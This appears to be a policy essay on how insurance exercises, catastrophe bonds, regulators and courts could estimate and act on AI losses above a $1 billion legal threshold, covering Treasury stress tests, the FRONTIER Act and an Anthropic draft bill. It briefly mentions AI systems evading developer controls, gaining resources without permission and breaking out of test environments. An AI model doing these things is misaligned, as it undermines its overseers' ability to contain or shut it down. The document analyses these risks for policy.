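The Treasury also specifies how much damage the attack does. Insurers must assume that the blast destroys all property within 100 meters, half the value of property between 100 and 300 meters away, and a quarter of the value between 300 and 500 meters away. Each insurer then identifies which of its customers are within that range or rely on the cloud provider, and applies the terms of their policies.

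In June 2026 the US Treasury published the results. The insurers expected about $14.6 billion in claims, including $12.9 billion from cyber policies and $1.6 billion from property and workers' compensation policies. The government would initially pay about $4.8 billion of the total, then recover 140% of that amount through surcharges on commercial insurance.

Each insurer is told to pick whichever cloud provider would cause it the largest loss, which probably makes the cyber figure too high. Suppose one insurer would lose $3 billion if provider A failed and $1 billion if provider B failed, and another would lose the reverse. Each reports $3 billion, for a total of $6 billion, but either failure alone would cost the two of them $4 billion.

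It is also impossible to tell from these totals how much of the damage would count as property damage under SB 53. The Treasury expects lost income to be the biggest cost for cyber insurers, and most of that would not count under the narrow reading of the statute. But cyber policies also pay to restore data, which probably would count. The $1.6 billion includes compensation for dead and injured workers, which would not count as property damage. An exercise designed for the AI laws would need to report destroyed property, stolen money and lost income separately.

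The exercise works because the Treasury does the hardest part itself. Officials supply three of the five components of a catastrophe model: the event, its physical effects and the share of value destroyed. Insurers supply the other two, which they know well, from their records of who their customers are and what their policies cover. For an AI attack that wipes customers' data, officials would have to state how far it spreads and how many victims have usable backups. If they assumed that half the victims had no backups when the true share was 80%, every insurer's estimate would be more than a third too low. The estimates might still agree closely, because they would all share the same mistake.

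### Why a detailed story has almost no probability

The Treasury asks insurers how much the attack would cost them but never how likely it is. Asking how likely this exact attack is wouldn't help much anyway, because adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate but the scenario itself less likely. The chance that terrorists will blow up a particular type of jet over particular coordinates at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. The useful figure is the chance of any attack of this kind. Suppose there are 200 comparable attacks on other sites, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 0.2% a year, so an underwriter who correctly gave 1 in 100,000 for the written scenario would understate the useful figure by a factor of 200.

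When the Treasury wants probabilities, it uses a commercial cyber model instead of the underwriters' answers about Ashburn. It ran 10,000 simulations of a self-spreading ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, applied to policies from 61 insurers. The modeled insured loss was zero for a 50-year return period, $3.3 billion for 100 years and $49.2 billion for 1,000 years. Restoring data made up 13.5% of the losses. If that share is the same for losses of every size, data restoration alone would pass $1 billion when the total reached about $7.4 billion, a loss expected somewhere between once in 100 and once in 1,000 years. This estimate is much closer to what the AI laws call for, but competing models of this kind can produce loss probabilities that differ fourfold.

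### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. War games about AI already exist, but they usually produce a story without a loss estimate. Insurers have the staff and customer data to produce an estimate, and the government can compel them to take part. In 2023, 57 firms took part in an exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, while the Treasury's 2017 exercise had an estimated 700 or more. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

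*Dark Speculation*, the theoretical paper behind the proposal, also has Daniel Carpenter as its first author. It goes further than the Treasury by having underwriters estimate each scenario's probability as well as its cost. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". An agency would write a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, including its actors, their decisions and the points at which a different decision would have prevented it. Underwriters would then estimate the event's frequency and cost. The agency would combine their figures with those for real events, publish the result and write the next story. Each round is meant to move one catastrophe out of the third group.

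The mathematics is a jump process, in which losses stay roughly steady until a catastrophe makes them jump. Each kind of catastrophe, *k*, has a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ, so it adds λ × ξ to the expected annual loss. The paper compares the exercise with an analyst who relies on past events but has some chance, π, of thinking of each imagined catastrophe anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate falls short by:

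shortfall = sum over all imagined catastrophes of (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the exercise produces three scenarios: a $2 billion loss once in 500 years, a $5 billion loss once in 1,000 years and a $20 billion loss once in 10,000 years. They add $4 million, $5 million and $2 million to the expected annual loss, or $11 million in total. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of each scenario would add $3.3 million on average. Together, the three scenarios imply a 0.31% annual chance of a loss above $1 billion, but the analyst's estimate would average about 0.09%.

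The paper also finds that the analyst's estimate has too little spread. It finds that the exercise is most valuable in its early rounds if people outside it gradually get better at thinking of such events. The exercise should continue as long as the next story is worth the work of writing and assessing it. Besides improving estimates, a story can lead people to take precautions. One in which an attacker gets nerve agent ingredients from a school laboratory may prompt someone to lock the laboratory, even if the loss estimate is poor.

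However, the shortfall formula compares the analyst's estimate with the exercise's estimate rather than with the true figure. The paper assumes that underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If the underwriters had overstated every rate in the example fivefold, the true figure would be $2.2 million, and the analyst's $3.3 million would be closer to it than the exercise's $11 million. The formula therefore shows that leaving out real risks makes an estimate too low, but not that imagining more disasters makes it more accurate.

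The formula also needs a finite average loss, and the result about spread needs a finite variance. A Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if its tail exponent is above 2, and most estimates for cyber losses are below 1. The paper cites work on similar models with extreme losses, but its formulas would not work for losses like these. Underwriters could easily fix this by estimating how often a scenario would cost more than $1 billion, rather than estimating its average cost.

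Other assumptions are harder to fix. In the model, catastrophes occur independently, although the paper acknowledges that attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new flaw. It also suggests that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions people have not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. For that reason, the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret, but outsiders can't check an estimate that relies on them.

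### How much remains unimagined?

*Dark Speculation* does not estimate the risk from events that nobody has thought of. If the scenarios don't overlap and their rates are right, their total is a minimum for the overall risk. The paper warns that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and forget that others are missing. SaferAI's nine scenarios, for example, included nothing like the Hugging Face break-in.

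A method from ecology could give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose two teams separately list ways in which an AI model could cause a billion-dollar loss. One lists 40, the other lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all scenarios, there are about 100 in total. The teams have listed 58 between them, so about 42 are missing.

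The true number of scenarios would probably be higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious disasters, which makes the overlap too large. The calculation also doesn't measure how likely each scenario is. Still, if two careful teams produced lists with almost nothing in common, that would be a good reason to doubt that either list is close to complete.

### Would underwriters calm exaggerated fears?

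Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would restrain "catastrophizing" about AI because it would give little weight to the least plausible stories. The terrorism exercise provides no evidence for this because insurers don't get to judge whether its scenario is plausible. They have to assume that the hijacking succeeds, that the malware works and that no critical-infrastructure exclusion protects them.

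According to *Dark Speculation*, anxious underwriters can inflate an estimate so much that a regulator needlessly bans or delays AI, and this is more likely in the early rounds. An analyst who had never heard the story might avoid the mistake. With calm underwriters, the exercise lowers the estimate, but the paper gets this result by assuming that the story is exaggerated and that underwriters judge a disaster's frequency better the larger it is. The second assumption seems unlikely, because underwriters have the least data about the largest disasters.

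Underwriters vary in how much disasters worry them. Many underestimated hurricanes before Andrew, and many pulled back from terrorism cover after 2001. When Britain's insurance supervisor asked underwriters how likely a worldwide cloud outage was, the middle half of their answers differed almost tenfold, so a regulator could be reassured or alarmed depending on which of them it asked.

Loss estimates can correct exaggerated claims about the size of a disaster, even without a probability. Someone who predicted that a week-long outage at one American cloud provider would cost insurers $500 billion would have to explain why insurers themselves expect about $13 billion. Estimates can also correct claims that are too low. Carpenter and colleagues mention an earlier exercise that put losses from an attack on nuclear power plants at more than $240 billion.

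### Why insurers refuse a risk

Unlike the underwriters in these exercises, insurers that sell cover lose money if their estimates are wrong, and many of them are limiting their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy. Other insurers are selling new AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found 461 combinations of an AI risk and an insurance product on which insurers had taken a visible position. Insurers offered cover for about 53% of these, excluded 20% and were unclear on the rest. The paper relied heavily on marketing material, so the share that would actually pay claims is probably below 53%.

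An insurer might refuse a risk even if it knew the probability exactly, so the exclusions don't necessarily mean that AI catastrophes are likely, or that nobody can tell how likely they are. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each policy has a 1% chance of paying out in full in any year. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2%, so the insurer would be fairly safe with $200 million in premiums and capital.

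Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies depend on the same AI model, and either all claim together or none do. Expected claims are still $100 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer would need $10 billion. If investors want 8% a year for providing the capital, premiums have to total about $107 million when the claims are independent and $833 million when they all arrive at once. Few customers would pay nearly eight times as much for the same chance of a claim, so the insurer might not offer the cover. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from a refusal by an insurer that had no idea of the probability.

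*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* tests failures at a major AI provider against six traditional conditions for insurance. Such failures are random enough, customers can't cause them on purpose, and providers' records of past outages give some idea of how often they happen. The main obstacles are that claims would arrive together and the premium would be too high for buyers. The paper found no public product that covers insurers for the combined loss.

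In its 2026 share-offering prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. This warning is also about the size of a loss, and a company could truthfully give it whether the chance of such an event was one in 100 or one in a million. Companies also list severe risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Limited capital is a real problem, though, even with government support. The federal terrorism program stops at $100 billion of losses a year, while one modeler's worst cases for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks reach $625 billion.

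An insurer's willingness to cover AI doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists two policy limits, $25 million and $50 million. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million on a policy loses the same amount whether the incident costs $60 million or $60 billion, so it has little reason to work out the chance that losses will exceed $1 billion. Cover also doesn't follow the record of incidents very closely. A companion paper matched the same risks to 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products covered losses from "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, although no incidents of it were recorded. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

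### What the price of a catastrophe bond would reveal

Financial markets can raise more money than insurers, and they produce a public price for the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes toward the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they eventually get all of it back.

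It is tempting to treat the coupon as the market's estimate of the probability. But investors want to earn more than they expect to lose, especially when they don't trust the estimate of the risk. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

They assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. The 2% is their own assumption, since no such bond exists. If one did, the public would see only the coupon and would have to guess the multiple. A 12% coupon fits very different levels of risk:

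| Risk multiple | Expected annual loss implied by a 12% coupon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 11 | 1.0% |

Reti and Weil put historical multiples at roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. The multiple would therefore be hardest to guess for AI. If the coupon rose from 10% to 14% after a frightening new model came out, it could be because investors thought a catastrophe had become more likely, or just because they were less sure how likely it was.

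The timing of the losses would also raise the coupon that investors demand. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, which is why many investors like hurricane bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down the shares of AI companies as well, so bondholders would lose money just when their other investments were falling. They would want extra compensation for that even if they knew the probability of a catastrophe exactly. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the coupon would have to cover the cost of those bets.

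A bond would be most useful for the AI laws if it covered losses just above their $1 billion threshold. Suppose it paid for property damage between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single incident. Investors would lose nothing at $1 billion, half their money at $1.25 billion and all of it at $1.5 billion. Their expected loss, as a share of their investment, would then lie between the chance of damage passing $1.5 billion and the chance of it passing $1 billion. If large losses followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, an expected loss of 2% a year would mean about a 2.5% annual chance of crossing the legal threshold. The bond's price would give a market estimate of that chance after subtracting what investors charge for uncertainty.

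Such a bond would need someone to decide whether an incident had happened and how much property it had destroyed. Reti and Weil consider basing payouts on court awards, which would be accurate but slow, or on measurable events such as an AI system gaining resources without permission, which would be quick but might not match the damage. They also consider using AI losses across the whole industry, which would provide little information about any one developer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* says that no AI catastrophe bond exists because there is no agreed trigger for payouts.

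The market would also start small. Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover at a coupon of 10% to 14%. That is at most half the legal threshold, although they think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. They add that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

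Differences between prices would be more informative than any single price. If two developers issued bonds with the same terms on the same day, investors' general nervousness about AI would affect both coupons, so a gap between them would be some evidence of which developer investors thought riskier. Reti and Weil's plan would make even this comparison less clear, because part of each coupon would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety, and that part would reflect the index's formula rather than investors' own judgment.

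Terrorism insurance premiums are also better at ranking risks than at measuring their size. The Treasury believes that workers' compensation premiums would probably be higher without the federal program, so their level is a poor guide to the risk. But where insurers charge for terrorism in these policies, the charge makes up 19% of the premium in Washington, DC, and 0.3% in Vermont, an order few people would dispute.

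### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that had to pay for AI catastrophes could require developers to open their records as a condition of cover, and so learn things that bond investors can't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm and when they make it worse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

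Insurers have a good record in some industries, where they have written safety codes, audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. They have a direct interest in estimating risk accurately, since they lose money if they set premiums too low and customers if they set them too high. An AI insurer could refuse cover until a developer showed it test transcripts, security logs and reports of near misses. The state laws, by contrast, give the public and state agencies mostly summaries that the developer wrote.

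But insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their inspections and conditions more than make up for this effect. Critics have found many cases in which they didn't. Some insurers checked only that customers had filled in the right forms, and some even encouraged customers to hide information that could be used in court.

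Competition can also make insurers' estimates too low. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win more customers, but underpricing can happen even when every insurer is honest. Suppose ten insurers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, about two-thirds of such estimates fall between half and double the true figure, and the developer buys from the cheapest insurer. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about a third of the true figure, so the insurer that wins the business has probably badly underestimated the risk.

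Trout therefore recommends a single specialized insurer for the major AI developers, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover only catastrophes, and the law would require developers to buy this insurance. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a mandate. With no competitors, the insurer would have no reason to cut prices to win business. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would want the insurer to inspect the rest thoroughly. The nuclear insurers' early accident estimates are an encouraging precedent, though nuclear technology changes much more slowly than AI.

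A single insurer would also produce only one estimate, with no rival figure to compare it with. Its owners would all be AI developers, who might share the same blind spots and would all benefit if regulators believed the risk was low. If its cover stopped below $1 billion, it would have as little reason as today's insurers to study larger losses. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by a developer that cover only that developer. A captive's premium would be the developer's own estimate of its risk, which the state laws already let developers make.

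## Could an agency or court act on such an estimate?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. California, New York and Illinois use the $1 billion threshold mainly to decide what a developer has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft would use it to help determine whether the government could stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, before any loss had occurred, that the model could cause a loss that large.

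Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, describes the standard as a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm must come from a model that creates or releases a biological weapon, evades its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack. Independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models and would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An evaluator who noticed such a risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

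The department would then present its evidence to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and no other federal agency could suspend the model. News accounts describe the $1 billion simply as "damage". If that includes lost sales, many more incidents, including the cloud attack in the earlier example, would qualify than under a narrow reading of SB 53.

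### Harder to stop than today?

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. In June, for example, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, which essentially forced them offline, and gave no official explanation (Duncan, 2026). The department did not need a loss estimate or a judge to impose the controls.

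Anthropic said that officials had exaggerated the danger. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technologies but called this concern vague and mistaken. A rule that makes officials prove their case would protect a company from an order like that one, but it would also protect a company whose model is dangerous in a way that nobody can yet prove. Apart from such orders, federal oversight relies mainly on a voluntary program that lets developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk.

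Critics also object to the evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Insurers face similar pressure to underestimate risk, but they at least have to pay when they are wrong.

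Anthropic has called the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some newer ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. That seems right, since lawmakers often use an early text as a starting point for bargaining.

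### The FRONTIER Act

Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it waiting in a House committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, including the threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Unlike SB 53's, its list of conduct includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. A human hacker who used a model to write new malware could therefore cause a qualifying loss under this bill, though probably not under SB 53.

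The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" without going to court first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and require only a preliminary determination. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to show there that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Courts could review final orders, but they could review provisional ones only on constitutional questions. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

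Both proposals put the burden of proof on the government and make the Commerce Department the only agency that can stop an AI model on these grounds. But the same estimate could be enough under one proposal and not the other. Suppose one respected cyber-risk model estimates a 1% annual chance of a billion-dollar loss and another estimates 0.25%. If the Secretary carefully explained why the first was better, the decision would have a good chance of surviving review under the FRONTIER Act, because the court would ask only whether it was reasonable. Under the other proposal, a judge would decide the question from scratch and might conclude that the government hadn't proved its case.

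The FRONTIER Act also comes closer than the other laws and bills to requiring the kind of estimate an insurer makes. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. In the earlier list of four invented events, the two that exceed $1 billion cost $7.4 million a year on average. Almost any popular model brings benefits worth more than that, so it would pass. But if losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less and no cap, the average loss is infinite, and no benefit could outweigh it. The test could therefore approve nearly every model or none, depending on the probabilities of the largest losses, which modelers know least about.

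A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis cross-posted from the Canary Institute's website, points out that this duty would cover only about five developers, that the Secretary would not have to act, and that the bill provides no money and no power to investigate incidents. The verification organizations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, but they could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, which would give them some reason to be strict.

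### What "imminent" and "material" could require

"Imminent" usually describes harm that is about to happen. A court that read it that way would ask how likely a billion-dollar loss is in the near future. If the annual chance is 0.22%, the figure from the four invented events, the chance of such a loss during a 45-day order is about 0.027%, or 1 in 3,700, which few judges would call imminent.

However, the FRONTIER Act defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A risk can be present even if the harm may be centuries off, just as a house on a floodplain is at risk on a dry day. On that reading, "imminent" would add little once a model was in use, and the outcome would depend on whether the risk was "foreseeable and material".

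Foreseeability may be easy to prove once someone has written the scenario down. A company that described an attack in its own risk report can hardly claim later that nobody could have expected it. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to write down fewer scenarios.

Courts have interpreted "material" in other fields without setting a numerical cutoff. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied the same approach to AI, a small chance of a $100 billion loss could be material even if the same chance of a $1.1 billion loss was not.

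The Supreme Court came closer to naming a probability in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The main opinion required the federal workplace safety agency to show a "significant risk" before tightening its limit on benzene. The opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing fumes significant. It left the agency to draw the line between the two. A 0.22% annual chance is higher than one in a thousand, but the comparison is loose because the Court was discussing the risk to each exposed person rather than the chance of a single large event.

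### How the government estimates losses from space launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already estimates in advance how much damage a private company's technology could do. It calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each commercial space launch it licenses, and the company must carry that much insurance or show that it could pay that amount itself.

The FAA's regulations set the probability cut-offs that the AI laws lack. For outsiders' injuries and property damage, the estimate must include losses with at least a 1 in 10 million chance. For losses to government property and to government staff involved in the launch, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property, or at the most available on the world market at a reasonable cost, if that is less.

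The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FAA's method in 2012. At the time, the FAA estimated how many people a failed launch could injure or kill at the chosen probability, multiplied that number by $3 million and added a flat percentage for property damage. For example, if the estimate was 20 people and the percentage was 50%, the company would need $90 million of insurance.

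The GAO found that the FAA had used the $3 million figure since 1988 without updating it. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $5.8 million by 2012. The flat percentage also ignored the number and value of the buildings that debris could hit. The GAO recommended that the FAA review its method regularly, because a low estimate exposes taxpayers to more of the cost and a high one makes companies buy insurance they don't need. Past launches offered little help, since no licensed launch had caused claims so large that the government had to contribute.

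People estimating losses from AI failures lack most of what makes a launch estimate possible. The FAA knows the rocket's weight, fuel and planned path, and it can use population maps and the physics of falling debris. Enough rockets have failed to give a rough failure rate. A safety system can destroy a rocket that goes off course, and the dangerous part of a launch is usually over within minutes, whereas an AI model may run for years on thousands of computers.

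The FAA's probabilities would also be far too strict to copy directly. All four invented events are much more likely than 1 in 10 million a year, so a developer's maximum probable loss would be at least $12 billion. The FAA applies its figure to each launch, not each year, but even 150 launches a year at that probability would have a combined chance of only about 1 in 67,000 of a larger loss.

A mistake in the maximum probable loss mostly changes who pays for an accident. The FAA uses a separate rule to decide whether a launch is safe enough to go ahead. That rule has no dollar figure and limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. It is a better precedent for stopping an AI model, because it concerns permission rather than insurance, and the regulator chose the number in advance.

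### Florida's model reviewers

AI regulators would also need a way to check a private company's secret model, as Florida did when insurers began using catastrophe models to justify higher premiums after Hurricane Andrew. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose members include experts in insurance, statistics, meteorology, engineering and computing, along with the state's insurance consumer advocate.

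The commission publishes standards for every part of a hurricane model, from its storm records to its software. A modeling firm submits documentation and a standard set of results. Specialists then visit the firm to examine code and data that it won't publish. The commission votes on each standard, and the model must meet all of them. When an insurer asks to change its rates, it has to estimate its hurricane losses with methods the commission has accepted, and it can't adjust the results to suit itself. The commission revises its standards regularly, so firms have to resubmit their models.

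Some of the standards test whether a model is logical, for example by requiring that estimated insured losses fall as deductibles rise. AI regulators could easily write similar rules, such as a rule that an estimate must not fall when a developer removes a safeguard. Other standards compare a model's results with insurers' claims from real hurricanes. This comparison would be much harder to make for AI, because there are no known claims from a qualifying billion-dollar loss.

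Accepted models can still disagree. The commission has accepted models from all three firms whose estimates for a repeat of Andrew differ by up to about $30 billion. Florida's main achievement is deciding which methods are acceptable before anyone applies them to a particular insurer. The state also paid universities to build a public hurricane model, which gives regulators an independent result for comparison.

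The FRONTIER Act would create something similar. Each verification organization would have to submit its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for approval, and could lose its license if technology made those methods obsolete. But the bill would license organizations rather than approve shared models, so a developer could still look for the licensed organization with the most lenient method.

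### One estimate, several decisions

Suppose a regulator has an accepted method and the developer's result is the 0.22% annual chance from the invented list. Whether the regulator should stop the model depends on the rule.

| Stop the model if a loss above $1 billion has | Developer's figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| More than a 1% chance in one year | 0.22% | Allow |
| More than a 0.1% chance in one year | 0.22% | Stop |
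| More than a 1% chance in five years | 1.1% | Stop |
| More than a 50% chance in one year | 0.22% | Allow |

The five-year rule assumes that the risk stays the same each year. It stops the model because a 1% chance over five years equals only about 0.2% a year, and the model's estimated risk is 0.22%. A court would be applying the 50% rule if it asked whether a catastrophe was more likely than not. At a constant 0.22% a year, a loss above $1 billion would become more likely than not only after about 315 years. A sensible court would ask instead whether the government had shown that the *risk* was above the legal limit.

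That question is harder because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 0.22% a year, and has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of five of that value. The average of the possible values is then about 0.8%, pulled up by the highest ones, and there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above 3%. A developer could report 0.22%, 0.8% or 3% from the same analysis, so anyone writing a rule with a 1% limit would have to specify which figure counts.

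### Who has to prove it?

Given the same uncertainty, there is a 69% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.1% a year and a 17% chance that it exceeds 1%. Under a 0.1% limit, the government would win if it only had to show that the risk more likely than not exceeded the limit. It would probably lose if the law required "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard in American courts.

Now suppose the developer has to prove its model is safe enough, as drug companies do before selling a new medicine. Under a 1% limit, it would win on the ordinary standard, because there is an 83% chance that the risk is below the limit. It would lose if the law required 95% confidence.

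Developers hold the test transcripts, security logs and records of near misses, which is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on them. However, they can't run trials of billion-dollar losses the way drug companies run trials on thousands of patients. Four years without such a loss show only that the rate is probably below 0.75 losses a year. A rule that required developers to prove with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 0.1% would probably ban every powerful general-purpose model. The government would rarely be able to stop a model if it had to prove that the risk was above 1%.

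A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to hand over their evidence and let the government take a model offline for a short time on a fairly low standard of proof. The government would need stronger evidence to keep it offline longer. The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of order have roughly this structure, but neither the 45-day nor the 90-day order comes with a numerical limit on risk.

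### The cost of a wrong decision

Stopping a safe model also has costs. In the invented example, the expected cost of losses above $1 billion is about $1.8 million over the 90 days of a final order. If users and the developer would lose $500 million of benefits in those 90 days, the order would cost about 270 times its expected savings. An agency that compared only expected costs and savings would almost never stop a model with a 0.22% annual risk.

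An agency could reasonably accept a higher cost than this calculation suggests, because the list may leave out worse events and the calculation ignores deaths. The agency can also reverse an order, unlike the loss of data that has no remaining backup. But the order would prevent less harm than the agency expected if users switched to a rival model that is just as dangerous, or if defenders lost a tool they were using to repair software flaws.

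If dangerous models are rare, even a good test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose an agency reviews 50 models a year, two of which could cause losses above the legal threshold. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be safe. This would be tolerable if flagging a model led to another week of testing, but much less so if it led to a ban.

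### How to get the answer you want

Both sides could change the result by choosing different scenarios. A developer that left out the invented $2.5 billion attack on a large cloud company would cut its estimate from 0.22% to 0.02%, well below a 0.1% limit. It could get the same result by arguing that the attack would count as several smaller incidents, or by reducing the estimated loss to $990 million. It could also divide one scenario into 20 variants and call each one immaterial.

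An agency could do the opposite and add scenarios. Adding four, each as likely as the attack on the large cloud company, would raise the estimate to 1.01%, above a 1% limit. All four might be plausible, but some might describe the same attack in slightly different words, and the agency would then be counting it more than once.

The best protection is to publish the scenarios and the method before anyone knows which model they will be used on, and to require a combined figure for the whole list. The US Treasury does the first part for terrorism by giving every insurer the same invented attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final finding would have to include an assessment that applied any relevant methods the Secretary had published. But that provision would not require the Secretary to publish any, so an agency that wanted more freedom could leave its methods unpublished.

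### Three other legal tests

Lawmakers could replace "material" or "imminent" with a more definite standard. One option is a stated probability and period, such as more than a 1% chance of a billion-dollar incident within five years. Another is a scenario test, based on how much damage an attack could do if the model's safeguards failed. A third is a capability trigger, which would apply when a model could do something dangerous and would not require a dollar estimate.

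| Test | What someone must show | Result for the invented developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and period | The chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1.1% in five years, just over a 1% limit | Experts may differ many times over |
| Scenario with failed safeguards | The loss if the attack succeeds | $2.5 billion or $12 billion, over the threshold | Ignores how unlikely the attack is |
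| Capability trigger | That the model can carry out the attack | Depends on its test results | Doesn't measure the damage |

In principle, a stated probability would be the clearest rule. Developers would know how much risk the law allows, and critics could challenge a specific number. To work, the rule would also have to specify whose losses count, whether safeguards are on, and whether to use the middle estimate, the average or a cautious upper figure. Even then, a 1% limit would treat models with estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% in opposite ways, although nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

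The scenario test would avoid arguments about probability and stop developers from relying on safeguards that might not work. But almost any capable general-purpose model could cause a billion-dollar loss in some scenario, so a law that banned every model that failed the test would ban nearly all of them. Developers would also get no credit for better safeguards. The test would be more useful for deciding how much insurance a developer needs, or how quickly it must be able to shut a model down.

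Lawmakers are already considering reporting requirements triggered by a model's capabilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Legislative text in the Senate record, published by GovInfo, lists as one danger of AI that it could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody has been harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this requirement as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face.

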